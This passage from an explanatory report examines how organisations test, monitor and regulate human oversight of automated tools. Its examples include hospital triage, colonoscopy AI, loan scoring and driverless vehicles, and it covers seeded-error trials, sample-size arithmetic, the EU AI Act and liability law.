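US law puts similar duties on makers of medical devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, before selling a device that can connect to the internet, a company must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. FDA guidance explains what evidence to submit. These rules cover the product but do not specify how many alerts a nurse can safely handle or how many staff a hospital needs when an attack disables its triage tool. The National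 Academies concluded that government guidance on AI has improved but cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

### When safety and security conflict

Making an override easy for a careful overseer also makes it easy for an impostor. Suppose nurses override a hospital's triage tool 200 times a day. Without a login, anyone who reached the keyboard could move a patient down the queue. But if nurses must log in for each override and each login takes 15 seconds, they spend 50 minutes a day logging in. Busy nurses may then leave one shared account open, which again lets anyone at the keyboard override the tool and prevents the log from showing who did it.

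One compromise is to require the login only for lowering a patient's urgency, which already needs a second clinician under the rule suggested earlier. An intruder could still mark every patient as urgent, leaving staff with no ranking. The system should therefore also warn a supervisor when someone raises the urgency of far more patients than usual.

Driverless vehicle companies have settled the same conflict in different ways. Aurora's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely, so an intruder who takes over an account cannot do so either. However, if a truck is stuck and cannot use the advice it gets, someone has to travel to it. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely at low speed, which may get it out of danger sooner, but Tesla has to protect this function. Staff can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and the system first checks the connection quality.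 Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. It had never used this tool outside training when it wrote to Markey in February 2026.

A car that can reject unsafe advice is protected against impostors and honest mistakes. But it may also reject good advice from an agent who can see that one of the car's sensors is wrong.

Publishing the details of a defence can help outsiders check it, but it can also help attackers. Nuro gave this risk as one reason for withholding technical details from Markey. An independent auditor can check a defence without making the details public, but outsiders then have to trust that the auditor checked the right things. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including its cybersecurity.

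Stopping a car can cause harm, as when stalled cars delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. An operator could let one agent stop a single car immediately but require two people to stop the whole fleet. The second rule would make it harder for an intruder to block a city, but it would also slow the response to a real fault. If the second person took two minutes to answer, every car would drive with the fault for two more minutes. The operator would therefore need two people with this authority on duty at all times.

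## How is the arrangement tested before release and watched afterwards?

Giving two people the authority to stop a fleet is useful only if somebody notices in time that it needs stopping. An organisation can test whether that happens before release and keep checking afterwards. The usual order is a hazard analysis, trials of people and machine together, a period of running the system alongside existing practice without acting on its output, a limited release, and then expansion if the results meet criteria fixed in advance. Later steps cost more and expose more people to risk, so it makes sense to start by finding the mistakes that the earlier steps can reveal.

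The evidence for the sequence as a whole is thin, even in medicine, where researchers have studied it most. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for research on what happens to medical AI after it is developed and found 18 usable studies, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

### Hazard analysis

A *hazard analysis* lists the ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds or buys it. Older methods mostly cover failures of individual parts. But a nurse can accept a wrong label even when the software is working as its developer intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to find unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA can include assumptions about what the operator knows and intends.

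The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, including both people and software as controllers. For each action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they ask why a controller might act unsafely and write a rule to prevent it.

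One line of such an analysis for a triage desk might look like this.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment came late |
| Hazard | A seriously ill patient waits in the non-urgent queue |
| Unsafe action | The nurse confirms "not urgent" for a seriously ill patient |
| Cause | The tool scored the patient without a breathing rate, and the screen did not show that it was missing |
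| Design constraint | The system must not accept "not urgent" until someone has recorded a current breathing rate |
| Test | Testers leave out the breathing rate and check that the system refuses the confirmation |

Turning an unsafe action into a constraint takes almost no thought. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, rewrites "the controller does Y in situation E" as "the controller shall not do Y in situation E". Finding the causes is harder, because one unsafe action can have several. A nurse may confirm an urgency label that is too low because confirming takes one click and raising the urgency takes a form, or because the nurse has learned from thousands of correct labels that checking is pointless. A breathing-rate rule addresses neither cause. Asking about timing identifies another scenario, in which the nurse confirms the right category but the patient gets worse an hour later and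 nobody checks again.

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to doctors' use of diagnostic AI. They found 12 unsafe actions, including accepting unverified outputs and ignoring the AI altogether, and 22 scenarios that could cause them. They left out poor data and algorithm failures, so a hospital would have to analyse those separately.

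Constraints need testing, as one remedy from Hagiwara and colleagues shows. They proposed alerting the doctor when two explanation methods highlight different parts of an image, and treated an overlap of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low. On their 40 test images of skin lesions, the overlap averaged only 0.13, so the alert would appear for nearly every image and doctors would soon ignore it. Hagiwara's team has not yet tried the interface with clinicians.

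### Trials of people and machine together

Trials can begin before the model exists. The National Academies describe "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which participants use what looks like a working system while an unseen person produces its answers. Researchers can combine these with sessions in which participants think aloud. A hospital could learn early, when the wording is still easy to change, that nurses read "category 4" as a diagnosis.

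Once there is a model, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) recommends comparing the existing diagnostic path with the same path plus AI, including the decisions that follow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a test of oversight should measure: whether people detect the problem, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort it requires and whether the situation recovers. Detection alone isn't enough, because a nurse may spot a wrong label at once and still fail the patient if the only person who can change it is unavailable.

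The trial should involve the same kinds of staff and working hours as actual use, such as new nurses on a night shift. Testers should also report results separately for cases where the system's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, for the reasons found in the laboratory experiments.

### Silent running

In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that identified 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there are no formal guidelines for silent trials, and some in the review used measures that were not clinically useful.

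*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical case, in which a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted how long each child admitted to its heart services would stay. For six months in 2024, the hospital stored the predictions out of clinicians' sight, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions.

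Silent running can expose problems that tests on old records miss. El Arab and colleagues report that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in children performed markedly worse in its first silent trial. A silent trial can also show how many alerts each shift would receive and whether the data arrive in time. But the model's output must be compared with a trustworthy outcome. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022), which describes the kidney model, counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

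A bank that runs a new model silently sees repayment only for applicants whom its existing process approves. A carmaker can compare the software's intended steering with the driver's, but once they differ, the car follows the driver and nobody learns where the software would have taken it. In every field, silent running cannot test whether people would accept or override the system's advice, because they never see it.

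### Limited release

After silent running, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a small pilot to learn whether staff understand the system, why they override it and what happens when it fails. It then recommends studying the system's effect on patients, with a comparison group from the same period. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* adds that a pilot should require human approval, limit the system's privileges and have a tested fallback.

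A hospital's plan for a triage tool might look like this. The limits are invented, and each hospital would have to justify its own.

| Stage | Where | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | One department, no visible output | Flags at least 90% of patients who later need critical care |
| Pilot | Same department, weekdays, nurse confirms every label | Nurses catch at least half of the planted errors, and triage takes no more than a minute longer |
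| Extension | Same department, all hours | No more patients get worse while waiting than in a comparison department |
| Expansion | Other departments, one at a time | The same limits hold at each |

People who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to call the result good enough, so they should choose the limits before seeing any results. Repeated checking can also mislead people who are trying to be fair. Suppose a tool makes no difference, and the hospital's statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the hospital repeats the test after each of ten equal batches of patients and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 19%. The plan should state how often the hospital will run the test and set a stricter limit each time.

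A pilot's results apply to the version that was tested. The hospital should consider testing again after changes to the model, its instructions, the screen or the system's permissions. A new font may need only a brief check, but a retrained model may need much more testing.

### How many cases are enough?

If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, n must be large enough that a system failing exactly that often would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

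0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The test requires about 3/p cases, or 30,000, if none fail. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000.

A system that meets the requirement can still easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. An organisation that budgets for exactly 30,000 cases is therefore relying on its system being far better than required.

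An emergency department with 200 patients a day would see 30,000 in five months, but may see far fewer of the cases that matter for the test. If 1 patient in 100 is having a heart attack, those 30,000 include about 300 heart attacks. Catching all 300 would show only that the tool misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the department would need 3 million patients, which would take 41 years.

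US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same arithmetic, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Waymo's driverless cars had covered close to that distance by mid-2026, across many versions of the software.

A trial in which no harm occurs therefore cannot prove that the risk of a rare harm is acceptably low. One alternative is to measure the steps that lead to the harm, because these happen more often. If a tool gives a dangerous label to 1 patient in 1,000 and nurses catch 60% of those labels, 4 patients in 10,000 will have a dangerous label that nurses miss. This calculation is valid only if the 60% was measured on errors as hard to spot as the tool's real ones. The other alternative is to limit the harm a failure can do, with measures like the breathing-rate rule or a maximum waiting time,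 which work however often the model is wrong.

### Seeded errors

The nurses' share is hard to measure from real errors because they are rare. Testers can instead place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among ordinary cases to see whether overseers catch them. Airports routinely use this method. Software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they found the weapons.

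If overseers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% range of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

The true rate is therefore roughly between 46% and 74%. In the triage example, between 2.6 and 5.4 dangerous labels per 10,000 patients would get through. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side of the estimate takes about 370 seeded errors. Results for a single type of error are even less precise, since catching 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

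At one seeded error for every 200 cases, 50 seeded errors take 10,000 cases. Adding them faster would make errors more common than in normal use, and staff might look harder or stop trusting the tool. Errors copied from the tool's past mistakes give a fairer estimate than absurd ones, such as labelling an unconscious patient "not urgent".

A bank can seed errors safely by inventing loan applications and removing them before any money moves. A hospital can do something similar with recorded scans. At a triage desk, testers would have to give the wrong label to a simulated patient, because a real patient could keep it if the software meant to correct it failed. Nobody should seed a braking failure on a public road, so driving tests need a simulator or a closed track, where drivers may be more alert than when driving home.

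### Safety cases and standards

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for every claim. It makes weak evidence visible. Suppose a hospital claims that its nurses catch at least half of the tool's dangerous labels. Catching 32 of 50 would be just enough to support this. If they catch only 30, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46%, so the hospital must find more evidence, weaken the claim or add another safeguard.

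*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) applied the AMLAS method to a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AMLAS links hazards in the hospital to specific safety requirements for the model. Hagiwara and colleagues, who favour STPA, rate AMLAS's coverage of how people interact with the model as minimal, so the two methods may work best together.

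UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no test mileage or pass mark. Because the standard mainly covers vehicles that no driver supervises, its evidence about people mostly concerns passengers, pedestrians, other road users and maintenance staff. It also calls for measurements in service that would show if an assumption in the safety case was wrong.

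ISO 21448 covers vehicles that cause danger when nothing has broken, either because the technology has limits or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Ford's cruise control, which was designed not to respond to some stationary cars, is an example. The developer has to look for dangerous scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and show that the remaining risk is reasonable. If drivers can be expected to look away, the developer needs evidence about what happens when they do, but can choose how to collect it.

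Medical device makers follow IEC 62366-1, the usability engineering standard. They identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause harm, improve the design through early tests, and then evaluate the final design with representative users. FDA guidance suggests at least 15 people from each user group for this last test. Fifteen people are enough to find a confusing screen but too few to estimate accurately how often users make a mistake. If none of the 15 makes a certain mistake, up to 18% of users still might. A short simulated session also can't show how carefully a nurse will check after a year of correct labels.

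None of the three standards sets a minimum for how often an overseer must catch the machine's errors.

### What to watch after release

For each case, the organisation should record the model's version, inputs and output, what the overseer saw and for how long, the final decision, any reason given for an override, and the outcome if it becomes known. Most summaries of these records can be explained in more than one way.

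| Signal | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The model is rarely wrong | Nobody is really checking | Seeded errors, time spent per case |
| Overrides increase | Staff have spotted a new fault and are correcting it | Staff have stopped trusting a good model | Compare a sample with outcomes |
| Staff catch fewer seeded errors | The new ones are harder | Staff are tired or have stopped looking | Repeat the old ones, compare by hour |
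| Inputs drift away from the training data | New cases are different but easy | The model is guessing | Check accuracy on the new cases |
| More reports of near misses (errors caught before they did harm) | Staff report more openly | More is going wrong | Count the same events in the logs |
| Few appeals | Decisions are mostly right | People don't know they can appeal | Re-examine a random sample |
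| Reviewers handle more cases an hour | The cases have become easier | Reviewers are rushing | Seeded errors at busy times |

A moderate override rate is just as hard to interpret. The loan officer in the earlier example corrected 150 errors with 435 overrides in 10,000 decisions. An officer who overrode 435 decisions at random would have the same override rate but would correct only about 22 errors.

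Average accuracy can hide problems too. El Arab and colleagues describe studies in which a model's probabilities became unreliable even though it still ranked patients well, and in which clinically important shifts in the data barely changed the overall score. In one hospital system, false positives varied with the scanner's manufacturer.

A model that works can appear to fail, because treatment prevents some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated, and prompt treatment saves 20 of those 40. The records then show 80 apparent false alarms instead of 60. If a developer retrains the tool on those records, the 20 patients saved by treatment count as patients who were never in danger. El Arab and colleagues cite research showing that monitoring that accounts for this feedback can avoid harmful retraining. At the least, the hospital has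 to record which patients received treatment because of an alert.

Staff notice things that logs don't record. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls staff reports of AI errors vital for safety but warns against adding much to staff's work. Staff will probably report more errors if they can press a button on the screen than if they have to fill in a two-page form.

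Every signal needs a limit at which somebody acts. If the hospital seeds 20 errors a month and staff normally catch 60% of them, it could investigate any month in which staff catch 7 or fewer. This would cause a false alarm about once every 48 months. If the true rate fell to 30%, the rule would trigger an investigation in 77% of months. Organisations seldom receive guidance this specific. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, cites an analysis in which 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

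### Do people lose the skill to step in?

Some of the best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres adopted an AI detector. After they had begun using it routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations done without it, Sánchez reports. All of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

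The study compared two periods without randomisation, so differences between the patients or in working conditions could explain some of the drop. A later Norwegian trial looked for a lasting effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI detector, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

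| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it. If so, the drop in performance may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that removes a tool for months, but would be less reassuring for one whose tool fails suddenly during normal use.

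The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also didn't measurably change how many polyps they found while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and all the inexperienced doctors had gained up to two years of practice, which could have masked a loss.

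People can also fail to acquire a skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling* (losing an ability) from *never-skilling* (not developing one because AI does the work a trainee would have learned from) and *mis-skilling* (learning the machine's errors). A before-and-after study of experienced doctors can detect only deskilling.

The usual remedies are to have staff do some cases unaided, teach trainees the task before they get the tool, and measure unaided performance regularly. The British Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* warns that errors become more likely when operators don't have to stay engaged. These proposals are reasonable, but nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough.

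Unaided practice can also harm patients. Going by the Norwegian figures, inexperienced doctors working without AI could find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100 examinations. Doctors can avoid this by practising on recorded cases, or by reading a scan unaided and then running the AI before anyone acts on the result. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in skill like the one in Poland, a hospital needs about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after, so it can check a department but not an individual doctor.

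### Stopping the system and working without it

The person who sees the danger should be able to stop the tool for the current case without asking anyone. A triage nurse can set aside the tool's label for one patient, and the nurse in charge of the shift should be able to switch it off for the department. Neither should have to prove first that the tool is faulty.

Few participants in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues noticed that the system was failing, so some decisions to suspend a system should not depend on someone noticing a problem. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance. The software can check for missing inputs itself. A named person needs to receive the performance results, have the authority to act on them and have a deputy for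 holidays.

An organisation can sometimes avoid switching everything off. It can go back to the previous version, if it has kept one that staff still know how to supervise. It can also narrow the operating limits, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways while it had no remedy for one of its recalls.

Work has to continue when the tool is off, and a plan that looks adequate on paper may not be. Suppose triage takes 4 minutes per patient with the tool and 6 without it. Two nurses can see 30 patients an hour with the tool but only 20 without. If 24 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 4 an hour while the tool is off, until a third nurse arrives. A bank has more time but less spare capacity. If its model decides 800 applications a day and its officers are already busy with the rest, a working week without the model leaves 4,000 people waiting, some of whom may lose the house they wanted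 to buy. The bank could keep a simple scorecard ready for the clearest cases.

Organisations should rehearse working without the system by turning it off on a planned day with extra staff present. The rehearsal shows whether the paper forms still exist and whether anyone remembers the old procedure, and it gives staff some of the unaided practice they need.

Restarting the system should require more evidence than stopping it. The manager whose queue is growing has the strongest reason to switch the tool back on, so someone else should confirm that the cause is known and the repair works. A changed system should go through a silent run and a pilot before it returns to full use, which can be short if the change is small.

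## What does the law require of the human role, and who is liable?

Some laws require an organisation to give someone the ability to intervene in a machine's decisions, but few require it to measure how often its overseers catch the machine's errors. If that person fails to intervene and somebody gets hurt, a court may have to divide the blame between the person and the companies that made or used the system.

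### What an overseer must be able to do in the EU

Most duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 concern *high-risk* systems. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally, such as a hospital that buys a triage tool. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do.

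| Article 14 | At a triage desk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | The nurse knows that the tool is for adults and can see when a measurement is missing |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The nurse knows that people tend to accept the suggested category |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse reads "category 4" as an urgency level and not as a diagnosis |
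| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The nurse can enter a different category |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The nurse in charge can switch the tool off, and staff carry on by hand |

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't state how many errors an overseer must catch or how quickly. Its only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not to loans or triage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

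### What the deployer must provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. An officer whose manager questions every override has little authority, even if the system has an override button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a system like those used for loans or emergency triage makes or helps to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring requirement by following the internal governance rules in EU financial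 law.

All of these duties fall on the organisation, which can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover under the Act for breaching them. The Act does not fine a nurse for missing a wrong label, but she may still face a negligence claim or a disciplinary hearing under other law.

Before the EU weakened the rule in 2026, providers and deployers of any AI system had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support the development of that knowledge. The wording of the stricter rule for overseers of high-risk systems did not change, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

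### Loans, triage and cars under the Act

The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a credit agency whose scores another company uses for its decisions, so the Act still covers a scoring system when the lender buys the scores. A system that handles complaints about refused loans is not high-risk unless it reassesses the applicant's creditworthiness.

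Emergency triage systems are on the same list. The Commission's example is a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that diagnoses will often count as a medical device, which can be high-risk by a different route. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that route covers products that an outside body must assess under existing EU law, and the safety components of those products. The boundary may be hard to draw for a tool that estimates urgency from a patient's pulse and complaint.

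The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars, because EU vehicle law regulates them. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, such laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, a range that includes Article 14 but not Article 26.

Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that adding a person does not take a system off the high-risk list, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for. This closes a gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR, which a lender can avoid by giving a person a real part in each decision.

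### When the duties start

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, emergency triage and others on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
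| Products such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. A private bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the Article 26 duties for years if it doesn't significantly change the design. This could discourage the bank from replacing a model that no longer suits its applicants. Routine retraining would end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

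The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (European Commission, 2026), issued on 19 May 2026, cover only which systems are high-risk and state that they are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Issue 6*, 2026). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

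### Driving law in the UK

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat has no duty to oversee the car while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in. While the feature is driving, the person in the seat is a *user-in-charge*, who is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding that arise from how the car drives. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour.

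The user-in-charge keeps some duties, including insuring the car and taking over when the car signals them to. They lose their immunity if they ignore that signal beyond the time allowed. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

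The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars that drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The immunity covers only authorised cars. A system like Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving needs constant supervision, so it cannot pass the test, and its driver remains as responsible as any other driver. People are especially bad at this kind of supervision, but the Act gives them no protection when they fail. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself.

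### UN rules for carmakers

UN vehicle regulations place duties on manufacturers for both kinds of system. Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that the driver has to supervise. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and give increasingly strong warnings if not.

Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping at SAE Level 3. The car must check that the driver is seated, belted and showing signs of being available, such as blinking or moving. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. The driver has that distance to recover while the system is still driving, unlike an inattentive driver in a Level 2 car.

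These UN duties concern the car's behaviour, so an approval body can test them on a track. But a track test will not catch every weakness. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford's monitor classified a distracted driver as attentive.

### Clinical decision support in the United States

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether it is meant to let a human review its recommendations. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must give recommendations to health professionals rather than patients. Its purpose must also include letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

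A tool that reorders chest X-rays fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may meet all four, in which case it needs no FDA clearance. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, partly because a clinician in a hurry cannot review much, and that would rule out many emergency triage tools. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives only one recommendation.

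A high-risk AI system in the EU remains high-risk when a clinician is involved, whereas in the US, software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can review its reasoning.

The US condition requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but developers don't have to show that reviewing it helps. In the experiment on antidepressant choices, clinicians did worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation than when they saw no recommendation. An explanation can therefore satisfy the condition and still lead clinicians to make worse choices.

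### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who have little control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. The title compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the systems they had to work with.

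A later case fits the idea fairly well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone, but it also blamed Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to address operators' automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, so she was not merely a scapegoat, but nobody faced criminal charges for how the company had designed that job.

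In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022), who had earlier run the loan experiment with Chen, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies can also do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for an agency to justify a faulty algorithm and to shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

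*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be *able* to override a system, but a regulator can mostly check only whether the organisation assigned and trained someone to do so. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI help, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the distinction between ability and procedure follows from the text of the Act.

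### Evidence before the system is used

Human overseers can still be useful despite this criticism. A nurse who misses subtle errors can still overrule a tool that ranks an unconscious patient as non-urgent, and someone refused a loan needs a person who can correct a mistyped income. The criticism is strongest when an organisation cites human oversight as its main evidence that a system is safe.

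Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public could review both. Trials with seeded errors could supply some of that evidence, but a small clinic may not see enough cases to run one. The provider could run one trial across many clinics, though the result might not hold for each clinic's staff.

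The AI Act puts duties on organisations, but many of them have little evidence of compliance to show an inspector. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce the required oversight. Spain's guide partly explains how to provide it, and the Commission's guidelines could do so too.

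A chart also doesn't show whether overseers can get help. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people the decisions affect. For example, a confident risk score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. This is a sociological argument, not a measured effect, but it suggests a practical reading of the "support" that Article 26 requires. A hospital could give the nurse a colleague to consult and a named contact at the developer.

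### Making companies share the cost

Another approach is to make companies pay when oversight fails, to give them a reason to make it work. The EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Under this directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove.

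Under the directive, when a defective product and a careless overseer both contribute to harm, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then seek a contribution from the overseer. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial loss, so a borrower wrongly refused a loan has to rely on other law.

Bauer considers whether contracts could do some of this work. Suppose a firm sells AI-written assessments to a bank and promises that a competent person stands behind them. The bank can't see whether this is true, but the firm could promise a payment if the arrangement fails. Let v be the bank's loss from a failure and θ the probability that the bank can prove it. A payment L makes the bank whole on average only if

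θL ≥ v, so L ≥ v/θ

If a failure costs 100,000 dollars and the bank can prove half of all failures, the payment must be at least 200,000 dollars. A court may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the actual loss. In Bauer's model, larger payments become enforceable if courts accept that keeping a capable human backup is a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has done so. The firm must also have enough money or insurance to pay. Even then, the contract would protect the bank and not the borrower.

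### The Tesla verdict

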